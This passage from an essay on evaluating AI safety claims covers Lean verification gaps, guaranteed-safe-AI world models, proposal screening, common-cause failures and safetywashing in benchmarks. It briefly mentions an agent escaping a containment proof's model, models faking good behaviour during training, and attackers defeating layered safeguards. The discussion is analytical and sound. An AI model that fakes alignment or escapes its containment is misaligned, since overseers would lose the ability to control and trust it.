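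Better software doesn't solve this problem. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous Sonny built tiny Lean files, most of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three that relied on altered definitions or types passed every automated check, including a second kernel, and only a person reading the definitions could catch them. In a real project, this reading can take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had managed to prove it. A successful proof is reassuring here because most mistakes in stating the theorem would make it false, but it wouldn't be reassuring for the guarded agent.

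A reviewer can also ask the author to prove that some real or toy system meets the theorem's assumptions, and that some plainly harmful action counts as unsafe. The second proof is impossible for the guarded-agent theorem, because its definition of "unsafe" does not take harm into account.

Formalisation still exposes a lot of pseudo-rigour. Deolalikar couldn't have used "polylog parameterizable" in Lean without defining it. The author who multiplied three failure rates to get one in a million would have had to state as a condition of the theorem that the layers fail independently. Lean would accept the theorem with that condition, and readers could ask whether the condition is true.

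### Guaranteed safe AI

In alignment, the specification gap is much wider than in number theory, because no agreed formal statement of "aligned" is waiting in a library.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way of working with this gap. The approach combines a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen; and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a bound on a probability.

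Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir 10 metres deep. In the world model, rivers and rain never raise the water faster than half a metre an hour, and open gates drain a metre an hour. The specification requires that the water never go above 10 metres. A simple override checks the level every hour and, if it is at 9 metres or more, holds the gates open for the next hour. If the level is below 9 metres at a check, it can't reach 9.5 before the next one. Otherwise, the override holds the gates open and the level falls by at least half a metre over the next hour. So a reservoir that starts below 9 metres never overflows, however clever or hostile the AI system is.

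But if a storm raises the water by two metres an hour, or a tree trunk jams the gates, the town downstream floods even though the theorem is still true. The specification could also be flawed. An override that left the gates open all year would satisfy it, but the town would run out of water.

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that problems like these prevent formal verification from working where it matters most. Proofs deal with symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete symbolic rules from which to prove what an AI system will do in the world. Even with such rules, a proof would require very detailed data about the starting conditions. Dickson also didn't expect advances in AI to remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

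Supporters can answer part of this from the original proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't require a complete model of the world, only one detailed enough for the specification and the setting. Where the facts are uncertain, the model can be conservative. An engineer who doesn't know how bad a storm could get can assume three metres an hour and build bigger gates.

This answer works for reservoirs and probably for many other machines, but it is much weaker for an AI system that talks to people or designs proteins. Nobody has a model of what a person might be talked into. A model certain to be right would have to assume that a person could be talked into almost anything, and then only a chatbot that never replied could be proved safe. Großmann describes an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction. If a new pathogen later appears that relies on a similar interaction,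 the same help becomes dangerous, and no world model written beforehand would have included the pathogen.

The verifier has limits too. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues that checking even simple properties of one simplified kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Partly for this reason, proofs about the ordinary software around an AI system are more promising than proofs about the system itself.

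*Containment Verification* (2026) treats the AI system as a source of arbitrary actions and proves that the software around it enforces a boundary whatever action it takes. The guarantee therefore doesn't weaken as the AI system gets more capable. But it depends on an explicit assumption that the boundary events in the proof's model match the real effects of the running software. If an agent found a way out that the proof's model didn't include, the theorem wouldn't cover it.

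No one can yet guarantee how advanced AI systems themselves will behave. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint research agenda, says that current methods can't give strong assurances about their behaviour, though further work might. Britain's research agency ARIA continues to fund such work through its Safeguarded AI programme, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in formal verification and related fields.

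Dickson was probably too pessimistic about one obstacle, the shortage of people who can write formal proofs. AI systems now write enormous ones in days, so that shortage is no longer much of a reason to go without them. But Alpöge's 17 million lines didn't improve anyone's model of biology or persuasion. As proofs become easier to produce, reviewers should spend less time checking whether a theorem is valid and more time checking whether its definitions and assumptions fit the real system.

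Machine-checked proof suits some safety claims but not all of them. Agarwal's theorem about universal alignment checkers is a natural candidate for checking in Lean. But researchers needed experiments to learn that real models get worse when developers optimize them too hard for an imperfect proxy, or that a trained system had learned the wrong goal. A reviewer who accepted only machine-checked proofs would have rejected those findings, along with most of what people now know about how AI systems fail.

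## The view that screening rejects too many good ideas

Critics of screening think reviewers become too strict because they rarely learn that they have turned away a good proposal. They soon find out when they pass a worthless one, because somebody then wastes two days on it.

The risk of rejecting good ideas is greatest in a young field. Alignment researchers still disagree about what the main problems are, so nobody knows which methods will work, and a test based on past successes favours proposals that resemble them. In the early 2010s, much alignment work was mathematical theory about idealised agents. A reviewer who took that as the model of good research might have dismissed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a crude trick.

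Critics also argue that missing an advance is much worse than reviewing a worthless proposal, because the advance might have prevented a serious accident, while the review takes only two days. If screening rejects whatever looks strange, it will also remove the most original of the good proposals, which may be the ones the field most needs.

### Continental drift

In January 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single land mass and then drifted apart. He had good evidence. The coastlines of South America and Africa fit together, and fossils of the same freshwater reptile, *Mesosaurus*, are found on both sides of the South Atlantic. Ancient glaciers had left marks in places that are now hot, such as India. Geologists explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had later sunk into the ocean. Wegener replied that continents are made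 of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on denser material, so a land bridge couldn't simply sink.

Wegener was much less convincing about what moved the continents. He suggested that a force from the Earth's rotation pushed them towards the equator and that tidal forces dragged them west. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak, and correctly argued that a continent couldn't plough through solid ocean floor without breaking up. Some of Wegener's figures were also badly wrong. From old measurements of longitude, he calculated that Greenland was moving away from Europe by more than ten metres a year, when the true rate is a few centimetres at most.

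Most geologists rejected drift for about fifty years. It always had some defenders, especially in the southern hemisphere, and by the end of the 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested a better mechanism, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust. Opinion changed in the 1960s, after researchers mapped the ocean floor and found stripes of magnetised rock on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, which formed as new crust emerged at the ridges and spread outwards. Continents ride on moving plates, so they don't have to plough through the ocean floor.

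Critics of screening often cite Wegener, but geologists rejected his theory of continental drift after careful review. His book went through four editions and several translations, and geologists held a symposium on the theory in New York in 1926. He would also have passed most quick tests, since he used clear terms, dealt with the rival explanation and named a measurement that could count against him. Wegener had claimed that the continents moved and that certain forces moved them, and many geologists mistakenly treated a refutation of the forces as a refutation of the movement. An alignment reviewer could make the same mistake with a training method that makes models more honest in careful experiments but comes with a bad theory of why it works.

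It is hard to tell how much harm the delay did. The decisive evidence came from sonar and magnetic instruments that navies had developed largely for submarine warfare, so it might not have come much sooner even if the idea had been better received in the 1920s. In 1963 two journals rejected a paper in which the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley explained the magnetic stripes. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews published the same explanation that September, so geology lost a few months at most, though Morley lost much of the credit. A false rejection does a field more harm when nobody else is close to the same idea, which is more likely in a field as small as alignment.

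### Gaps between primes

In April 2013 Yitang Zhang submitted a paper on a famous old problem to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the subject. He was a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire in his late fifties who had published very little and had once worked in a sandwich shop when he couldn't find an academic job. Judged by his record alone, he looked like the people whose papers mathematicians had learned to ignore.

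Prime numbers become rarer as they get larger. Among numbers with a hundred digits, the average gap between primes is about 230. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes are only 2 apart, such as 11 and 13, but before Zhang, nobody had proved this for 2 or any other fixed distance. Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs are less than 70 million apart.

The journal accepted the paper in about five weeks, though review in mathematics often takes many months. Experts could check it quickly partly because they knew what had been missing. In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had shown that such a result would follow if the primes were spread among sequences like 3, 7, 11, 15 a little more evenly than anyone could prove. Several specialists had tried and failed to prove that they were. Zhang showed that a weaker kind of evenness was enough, and then proved that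 the primes have it. The referees were familiar with his methods, so they could follow each step. Other mathematicians started improving the result at once, and by the following April had reduced 70 million to 246.

So an unknown author's idea can still be recognized if the field has an agreed problem and experts who can check the work. Zhang's success is an argument against screening by reputation, but not against screening by content, which he would have passed. His case is less reassuring for alignment proposals, because a referee seldom has an agreed missing step to look for and, like the geologists of 1926, may have to weigh mixed evidence for a claim that nobody can yet check directly.

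Both stories also end well, which is why people tell them. We forget most rejected ideas that were wrong, and any good ones that nobody rescued, so we can't use famous cases to estimate how often screening goes wrong.

### What a screening test costs

Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive and 5 are good. A quick test rejects 90 per cent of the bad ones and 20 per cent of the good ones. On average it passes 99.5 bad proposals and 4 good ones, so only about 4 per cent of what passes is good. The test classifies about nine in ten proposals correctly, but there are so many bad proposals that the tenth it wrongly passes far outnumber the good ones.

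Reviewers could then apply a second test with the same error rates. If the tests are independent, about 10 bad proposals and 3.2 good ones remain, so 24 per cent of those that pass are good. The table continues the calculation, on the assumption that a full review takes two days.

| Tests applied | Bad proposals left | Good proposals left | Share that are good | Days to review the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
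| None | 995 | 5 | 0.5% | 2,000 |
| One | 99.5 | 4 | 4% | 207 |
| Two | 10 | 3.2 | 24% | 26 |
| Three | 1 | 2.6 | 72% | 7 |

These rates are invented, but they illustrate the critics' worry. The first test saves 1,793 days of reviewing and, on average, rejects one good proposal. Anyone who thinks a good proposal is worth more than that much reviewing, about eight years of work for one reviewer, should prefer to read every proposal. Eight years is not an excessive amount of time to spend finding a real advance in AI safety.

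Each extra test saves less time per good proposal lost, because fewer bad proposals are left for it to remove. Adding the second test saves 181 days and loses 0.8 of a good proposal, so it makes sense only if a good proposal is worth less than about 226 days. For the third test, the threshold is 30 days. Reviewers who keep adding tests until nearly every proposal that passes is good have probably added too many.

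But reading every proposal would take 2,000 days. Suppose the reviewers have 200. With no test, they can read 100 proposals picked at random and will find, on average, half a good one. With one test, they can read nearly everything that passes and will find almost 4. When time is this short, not screening loses far more good ideas than screening does. A second test would lower the number found to 3.2 and leave most of the 200 days unused. So the right amount of screening depends on the reviewing time available, and critics who want fewer false rejections should mainly ask for more reviewers.

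The figures for two and three tests hold only if the tests are independent, meaning that among the bad proposals, and separately among the good ones, passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Real tests often aren't independent. If confident prose helps a proposal pass both tests, a well-written bad proposal that passes one will probably pass the other. If the second test catches only half of the bad proposals that reach it, about 50 remain alongside the 3.2 good ones, and 6 per cent of the proposals that pass are good, instead of 24 per cent. If the second test merely repeats the first, the share stays at 4 per cent. A reviewer who multiplied the error rates anyway would make the same mistake as the author with the three safety layers.

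Good proposals, too, can fail several tests for the same reason. Two tests that both penalise unfamiliar vocabulary will mostly reject the same good proposals, so adding the second rejects fewer additional ones than the table suggests. But the rejected proposals then come from the same kind of author every time, usually an outsider.

### The rules at arXiv and LessWrong

Gatekeepers now face this problem on a large scale. arXiv is the main website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), the site's announcement of a new limit, it received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. About 300 volunteers moderate the site, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026), which comes to roughly 135 papers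 each that month.

Since 1 October, each person may submit only two papers to arXiv per calendar month, in any subject. Rejected papers count towards the limit, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted in a summary on Mastodon, but papers that a co-author submits don't. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Avasthi (2026), who wants scientists to share more unfinished work, objects that arXiv's limit of two submissions a month makes the amount of science on the site depend on how much time its volunteers have. She points out that submissions also doubled between 2016 and 2024, so growth alone isn't a sign of junk. She argues that if a small share of authors causes most of the trouble, arXiv should target them. A business that mass-produces papers can get round the limit by rotating who submits, but a laboratory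 that finishes three papers together can't post them all in the same month unless its members share out the submitting. Because a rejected paper still counts toward the limit, authors also have a reason to hold back anything a moderator might dislike.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, had already given the moderators' side in a statement that Gault (2026) quotes. He agreed that a fairly small proportion of authors was responsible, but said they were taking up so much of the moderators' time that good papers could wait days or weeks. As with the 200 days, careful authors also lose when the queue is full of junk.

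The limit seems fairly harmless to unusual ideas. Few people with one strange theory have three papers ready in the same month, and those who do can post the third a few weeks later. The problem Avasthi raises about rejected papers is more serious, because it affects authors who are unsure whether a moderator will understand them. But another recent arXiv rule probably matters more. Gault reports that since January new authors have needed an endorsement from someone who already posts there, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. A lecturer with a university address but no contacts in the field could have posted a first paper last year and now has to find an endorser.

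A rule that arXiv announced in May is much less likely to hurt good work. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, but only on "incontrovertible evidence", according to CERN Courier (2026). Such evidence includes citations to papers that don't exist and notes that the model has left in the text, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers. An author with a real result can easily remove these before submitting, but so can someone with a worthless paper, so the rule will miss many bad submissions.

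Avasthi would prefer arXiv to sort papers by the records that real work leaves, such as raw data, code and version histories. Papers with good records would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. This would suit experiments on AI systems better than a proof like Zhang's or an argument like Wegener's, which draws mostly on other people's published findings.

LessWrong, the forum where eggsyntax published the list of warning signs, carries a good deal of alignment research and has tried to control how language models are used to write posts. Its moderators set out their first rules in 2025, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. Established users could use a language model as an assistant if they vouched for everything in the result, spent at least a minute on every 50 words, and avoided the typical chatbot style. In practice this amounted to a ban on LLM writing.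 When the moderators revised the rules in 2026, they admitted that they had enforced the ban fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against existing ones.

The revision, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, allows text from a language model if the author puts it in a labelled block. Text that a person wrote and a model substantially rewrote also needs the label. Authors may still use a model for research without a label if they write up the results in their own words. An automatic detector now rejects unlabelled LLM text from established users as well as newcomers. The moderators' reason is that readers take a post as a statement of what its author believes. An author who lets a model rephrase the argument may have to defend claims they never meant to make.

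Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that he dictates many of his posts and has a language model tidy the transcript. He read the new rule as requiring him to label several widely read posts on interpretability, and he expected readers to take the label as a sign of junk. The moderators replied that light tidying of dictation was fine and that their detector wouldn't have flagged any of the posts he listed. But they wouldn't let authors decide whether they stood behind a model's text, because even experienced users had been surprisingly bad at judging this. Another user, who had written two thirds of a long series in much the same way, supported Nanda. This user later reread the tidied transcripts, found them "basically useless" for other readers, and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand.

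LessWrong's rule concerns wording, so an author with a good idea can satisfy it by writing the post themselves, which might take an afternoon. People who aren't fluent in English may write in their own language and have a model translate word for word. A reputation or an endorsement takes longer to acquire, so rules that require those will probably turn away more good work.

The Effective Altruism Forum, which also hosts discussion of AI safety, has a milder policy. It requires authors to disclose their use of language models and gives weak posts less prominence, but mostly lets readers choose what to read. One daily reader complained of 15 to 20 new posts a day, most of them apparently machine-written, and asked for stricter rules so that newcomers with something to say would be easier to find. Hardly anyone was reading those newcomers, even though no moderator had rejected them.

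### Rejection without a reason

The commenter who recognised their own project among the signs in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* said they had half persuaded themselves that the warning didn't apply and kept working, with a constant sense of dread. They wrote to experts but got no answer, and thought this was probably because the experts were swamped with similar-looking nonsense. They wouldn't post the ideas publicly in case the ideas were good. Eventually they decided to write a paper for peer review, because referees would be obliged to evaluate it in good faith and the commenter saw no other way to free themselves from the project.

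The commenter doesn't report whether the idea was any good, so we can't count this as a lost advance. They also thought eggsyntax was right not to soften the advice. But the table omits the harm that silence did to this author, who was neither corrected nor able to move on.

Giving each rejected author a short, specific reason, such as "you never say how to compute the index", would help reviewers correct some false rejections. In the example with one test, reviewers reject about 900 proposals. Spending five minutes on each reason would add about 75 hours, less than a twentieth of the time that the full reviews take. Most authors would probably disagree with the reason, but an author whose good proposal the reviewer had misread could reply with the page number.

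### What data would settle the dispute

Fully reviewing a random sample of rejected proposals is a poor way to check whether screening loses good work when good proposals are rare. In the example, about one rejected proposal in 900 is good. Someone who reviewed 100 rejects would find no good ones about nine times in ten, and might conclude that the test was harmless when it was losing a fifth of the good work. They would need to review about 2,700 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one.

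Researchers can also follow what happens to rejected work. In 2015 Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero published a study of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. On average, the judgements of editors and referees predicted how often other scientists later cited a paper. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without consulting referees. The journals accepted only about 6 per cent of manuscripts, so editors choosing at random would still have had roughly a two in five chance of rejecting all 14. The editors could tell decent papers from weak ones, but there is little sign that they could recognise exceptional ones. A similar study of alignment would be harder, because a rejected medical paper usually appears in another journal, whereas a rejected forum post may never appear anywhere else. Researchers could start with the list of rejected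 posts that LessWrong publishes.

Planting good work among the submissions would be more efficient. Experts could choose 50 sound papers that the reviewers haven't seen, remove the authors' names, and submit them with everything else. The reviewers would agree to such trials beforehand but wouldn't know when one was under way. If they rejected 10, the best estimate of the false rejection rate would be 20 per cent, with a likely range of about 11 to 33 per cent. The experts could also rewrite 25 of the papers, chosen at random, in the clumsy, excited style of an amateur. If the reviewers rejected many more of these than of the other 25, they would be judging the style.

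The two sides could agree in advance on how to interpret the results. If reviewers rejected 2 of the 50, critics would have little to complain about. If they rejected 25, the people running the screen would have to loosen it and find time for the extra reviews.

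## Whether precise numbers mean anything when their assumptions are unstated

Reviewers disagree about how to interpret exact figures in a safety proposal. Some take them as a sign of seriousness, because other people can check a figure like "one in a million" and find it wrong, whereas "very unlikely" commits an author to almost nothing. Others take them as a warning, because a single number can hide several doubtful judgements.

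Both groups can cite the value coherence index as evidence. Its promised failure rate of one in a million is badly wrong, but readers can see why only because the proposal includes the number and the multiplication behind it.

### Three layers with one weakness

The calculation, 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, is correct only if the layers fail independently.

Suppose the author measured the three rates in ordinary tests, and there is a 5 per cent chance that real use will involve a common cause of failure that the tests lacked and that defeats all three layers. For example, the same language model might run every layer, and attackers might find a phrasing that it always misreads. The chance of failure is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.000001, or about 5 per cent, which is 50,000 times the author's figure. Improving each layer so that it failed only 1 time in 1,000 would reduce the product to one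 in a billion, but the real chance of failure would still be about 5 per cent.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates can give the wrong combined rate even if the measured rates already include every shared cause. Three layers that each miss 1 attack in 100 might all miss the same ones, or there might be no attack that all three miss, so the combined rate could be anything from zero to 1 in 100. If a tenth of each layer's misses have a cause that also defeats the other two, the combined rate is about 1 in 1,000.

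Engineers call these common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on them, beginning with guidance published in 1975.

The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. The systems shared no fluid, and a pilot could fly the plane with any one of them. Haynes (1991) recalls that the designers put the chance of losing all three at one in a billion. He was captain of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, on 19 July 1989 when the fan in the tail engine broke apart and the fragments cut the lines of all three systems. The crew steered with the throttles of the other two engines and reached an airport, but the US National Transportation Safety Board counted 111 deaths among the 296 people on board.

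A second reassuring figure failed that day. *No Left Turns*, a NASA safety presentation (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2008), reports that the engine had completed 16,899 flights, within a limit of 18,000 that included a safety factor of three. But the engineers who calculated the limit assumed that the parts had no defects, and this fan's rotor had contained microscopic flaws since it was made.

Alignment researchers often recommend using several imperfect safeguards together, but how much this reduces risk depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that if ten techniques each fail 1 time in 10 and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the figure is 1 in 10, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

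Dung and Mai then considered seven real techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and the training of strong models by weaker ones were all vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour. Debate between AI systems and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, shared only one clear weakness. These are the researchers' own judgements, which they call exploratory. Still, anyone who wants to multiply failure rates needs at least this kind of analysis first.

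### The chance that the argument is wrong

Independence is only one of the assumptions that can fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula that allows for any flaw in an argument. They pointed out that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability if the calculation is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

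P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose that 1 argument in 1,000 of this apparent quality has a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if this one does. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more careful version of the original calculation would barely change the total unless it also made a flaw less likely.

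Flawed arguments are probably more common than the example assumes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In mathematics, *Errors in Proofs* reports that a third of 51 published papers that one careful mathematician had reviewed contained an error. These were only the papers he happened to review, so the share among all published mathematics papers could be quite different.

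A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula also needs P(X|not A). *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* suggests that when a proof turns out to be flawed, the theorem is usually true anyway. Something similar happened with an American particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that it was safe, partly because the Earth has survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. After the accelerator had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. People can only look back at their planet's record if the planet has survived, so they would see a good record even if such collisions often destroyed planets. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

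An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so extra uncertainty can raise it much more than lower it. The objection that uncertainty might just as easily lower the risk holds for an estimate of 50 per cent, but not for one this small. A better objection to the formula is that nobody knows P(X|not A), so the formula replaces one number with two guesses. Ord and colleagues accept that this probability is very hard to estimate. But a reviewer can still use the formula to work out how low it would have to be. If 1 in 100 arguments like the author's is flawed, the total risk stays below one in a million only if the system fails less than 1 time in 10,000 when the argument for its safety is wrong. The author would need a separate reason to believe that.

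The best remedy is to give separate reasons, each covering a possible failure of the one before it, as Giddings and Mangano did in a 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays without coming to harm. If they had no charge and were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays should already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

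Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster in their study. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> in a talk. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, so the study is more convincing without it.

### The space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared two estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

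Past flights supported the engineers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Many of the failures involved new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets. He thought very careful inspection might bring this below 1 in 100, but doubted that 1 in 1,000 was possible.

NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If officials meant that it ought to be, they had reported a requirement as an estimate.

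NASA officials also misused the term "safety factor". On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, in one case through a third of the seal's radius. Because a seal in an experiment had failed only when cut three times as deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the seals weren't supposed to erode at all. Feynman explained that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

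Feynman's own estimate for the main engines was rough, but readers could follow each step and say which one they thought was wrong. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, with perhaps 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the chance was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the risk from problems that engineers already knew about.

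The shuttle's flight record could not have justified the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger*, which at the usual 95 per cent confidence rules out only loss rates above about 12 per cent. To show a rate that low from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights in a row without a loss.

By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights. The chance of losing two or more was about 39 per cent if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was. This is a point in favour of exact numbers, since nobody could have tested in this way a promise that the shuttle was "extremely safe".

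### What a safety score assumes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. A safety score depends on the assumption that the tasks measure safety, though it may seem more trustworthy than multiplied guesses because it comes from real measurements.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether many AI safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the single scale on which the models differed most. This scale accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in scores. They used each model's position on it as its capability score, then checked how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings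 are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used to study how people can supervise stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
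| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | It lacks knowledge that is useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average, so the first four benchmarks tracked general ability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher score and present it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

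A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit. But the score can't show that a new safety method caused the improvement unless someone also tests the same model without it. The weaker correlations also call for caution. With only 26 models, a correlation of about 0.3 in either direction could easily be due to chance.

The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of tasks. Ren and colleagues examined calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it rewards right answers as well as calibration. Another measure, which isolates the error in confidence, had a correlation of only 0.20.

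Later work has mostly supported the warning, though results vary. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that several kinds of safety benchmark agreed more closely with capability tests than with one another.

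Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. How a benchmark was scored predicted which others it would agree with more reliably than its subject did. One popular test of bias, BBQ, includes items like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests better than rankings on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

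A model can outscore others on some safety benchmarks without being able to tell safe from unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels the unsafe ones. They calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 real models. On AgentHarm, the model with the best safety score was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker models tested. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries to help and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

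Wang and colleagues also reported that one of their own early findings did not hold up. With seven models, they had found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude.

### Personal estimates

Many AI researchers have given a personal probability that AI will cause human extinction. A researcher who says "my guess is 10 per cent" has stated plainly where the number comes from, although critics sometimes dismiss such figures as pseudo-rigorous. The number becomes misleading when someone quotes it as a finding.

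These numbers are guesses because alignment, unlike aviation, has no long accident record and no well-understood ways of failing. Navaie notes that aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but rejects any such numerical target for alignment.

Readers can check a derived number by repeating the derivation. They can ask where each input came from, change it, and see how much the result moves. A personal estimate has no derivation to repeat, and if a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. But readers can still ask the forecaster for a date and a definite event, since "doom" might mean extinction or only a permanent loss of human control. They can also check for consistency, because someone who gives an event a 10 per cent chance by 2040 can't also give it a 5 per cent chance by 2100.

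The forecaster's other predictions also help show how to interpret a number. If a researcher has given 50 events a 10 per cent chance each, about five should have happened. If 20 did, the researcher's "10 per cent" means something closer to 40. But a good record on next year's events is only weak evidence that someone's extinction estimates are accurate. As a closer test, Ord and colleagues suggest asking what an estimate of a great disaster implies about smaller, more frequent ones. Someone who expects AI systems to escape human control within ten years should be able to say how many lesser incidents they expect in the next two years, and of what kinds.

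Some authors combine guesses until the result looks like a derivation. They might split a catastrophe into six steps, guess a probability for each, and multiply them to get 4.7 per cent. Splitting the problem up helps because critics can dispute one step at a time. But if all six guesses are too high or too low by a factor of 1.3, the answer is off by a factor of nearly five, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 23 per cent. The result is still a personal estimate, and the decimal place is misleading.

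### What makes a number informative

A reader first needs to know what the number measures. If a one-in-a-million chance of failure is per action, and the system's copies together take a million actions a day, there will be about one failure a day. The system would be hundreds of millions of times safer if the figure were instead the chance of any copy failing in a year.

The author should then test the most important assumption, which in the three-layer example is that the layers fail independently. This could take little work. Suppose the author runs 30,000 trial attacks and sends every attack through all three layers, even if the first one catches it. Each layer misses 300, or 1 in 100, as claimed. If the layers were independent, an expected 0.03 attacks would get past all three, so the author should probably see none. If 12 get through, the combined rate is 1 in 2,500, which is 400 times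 the claimed rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

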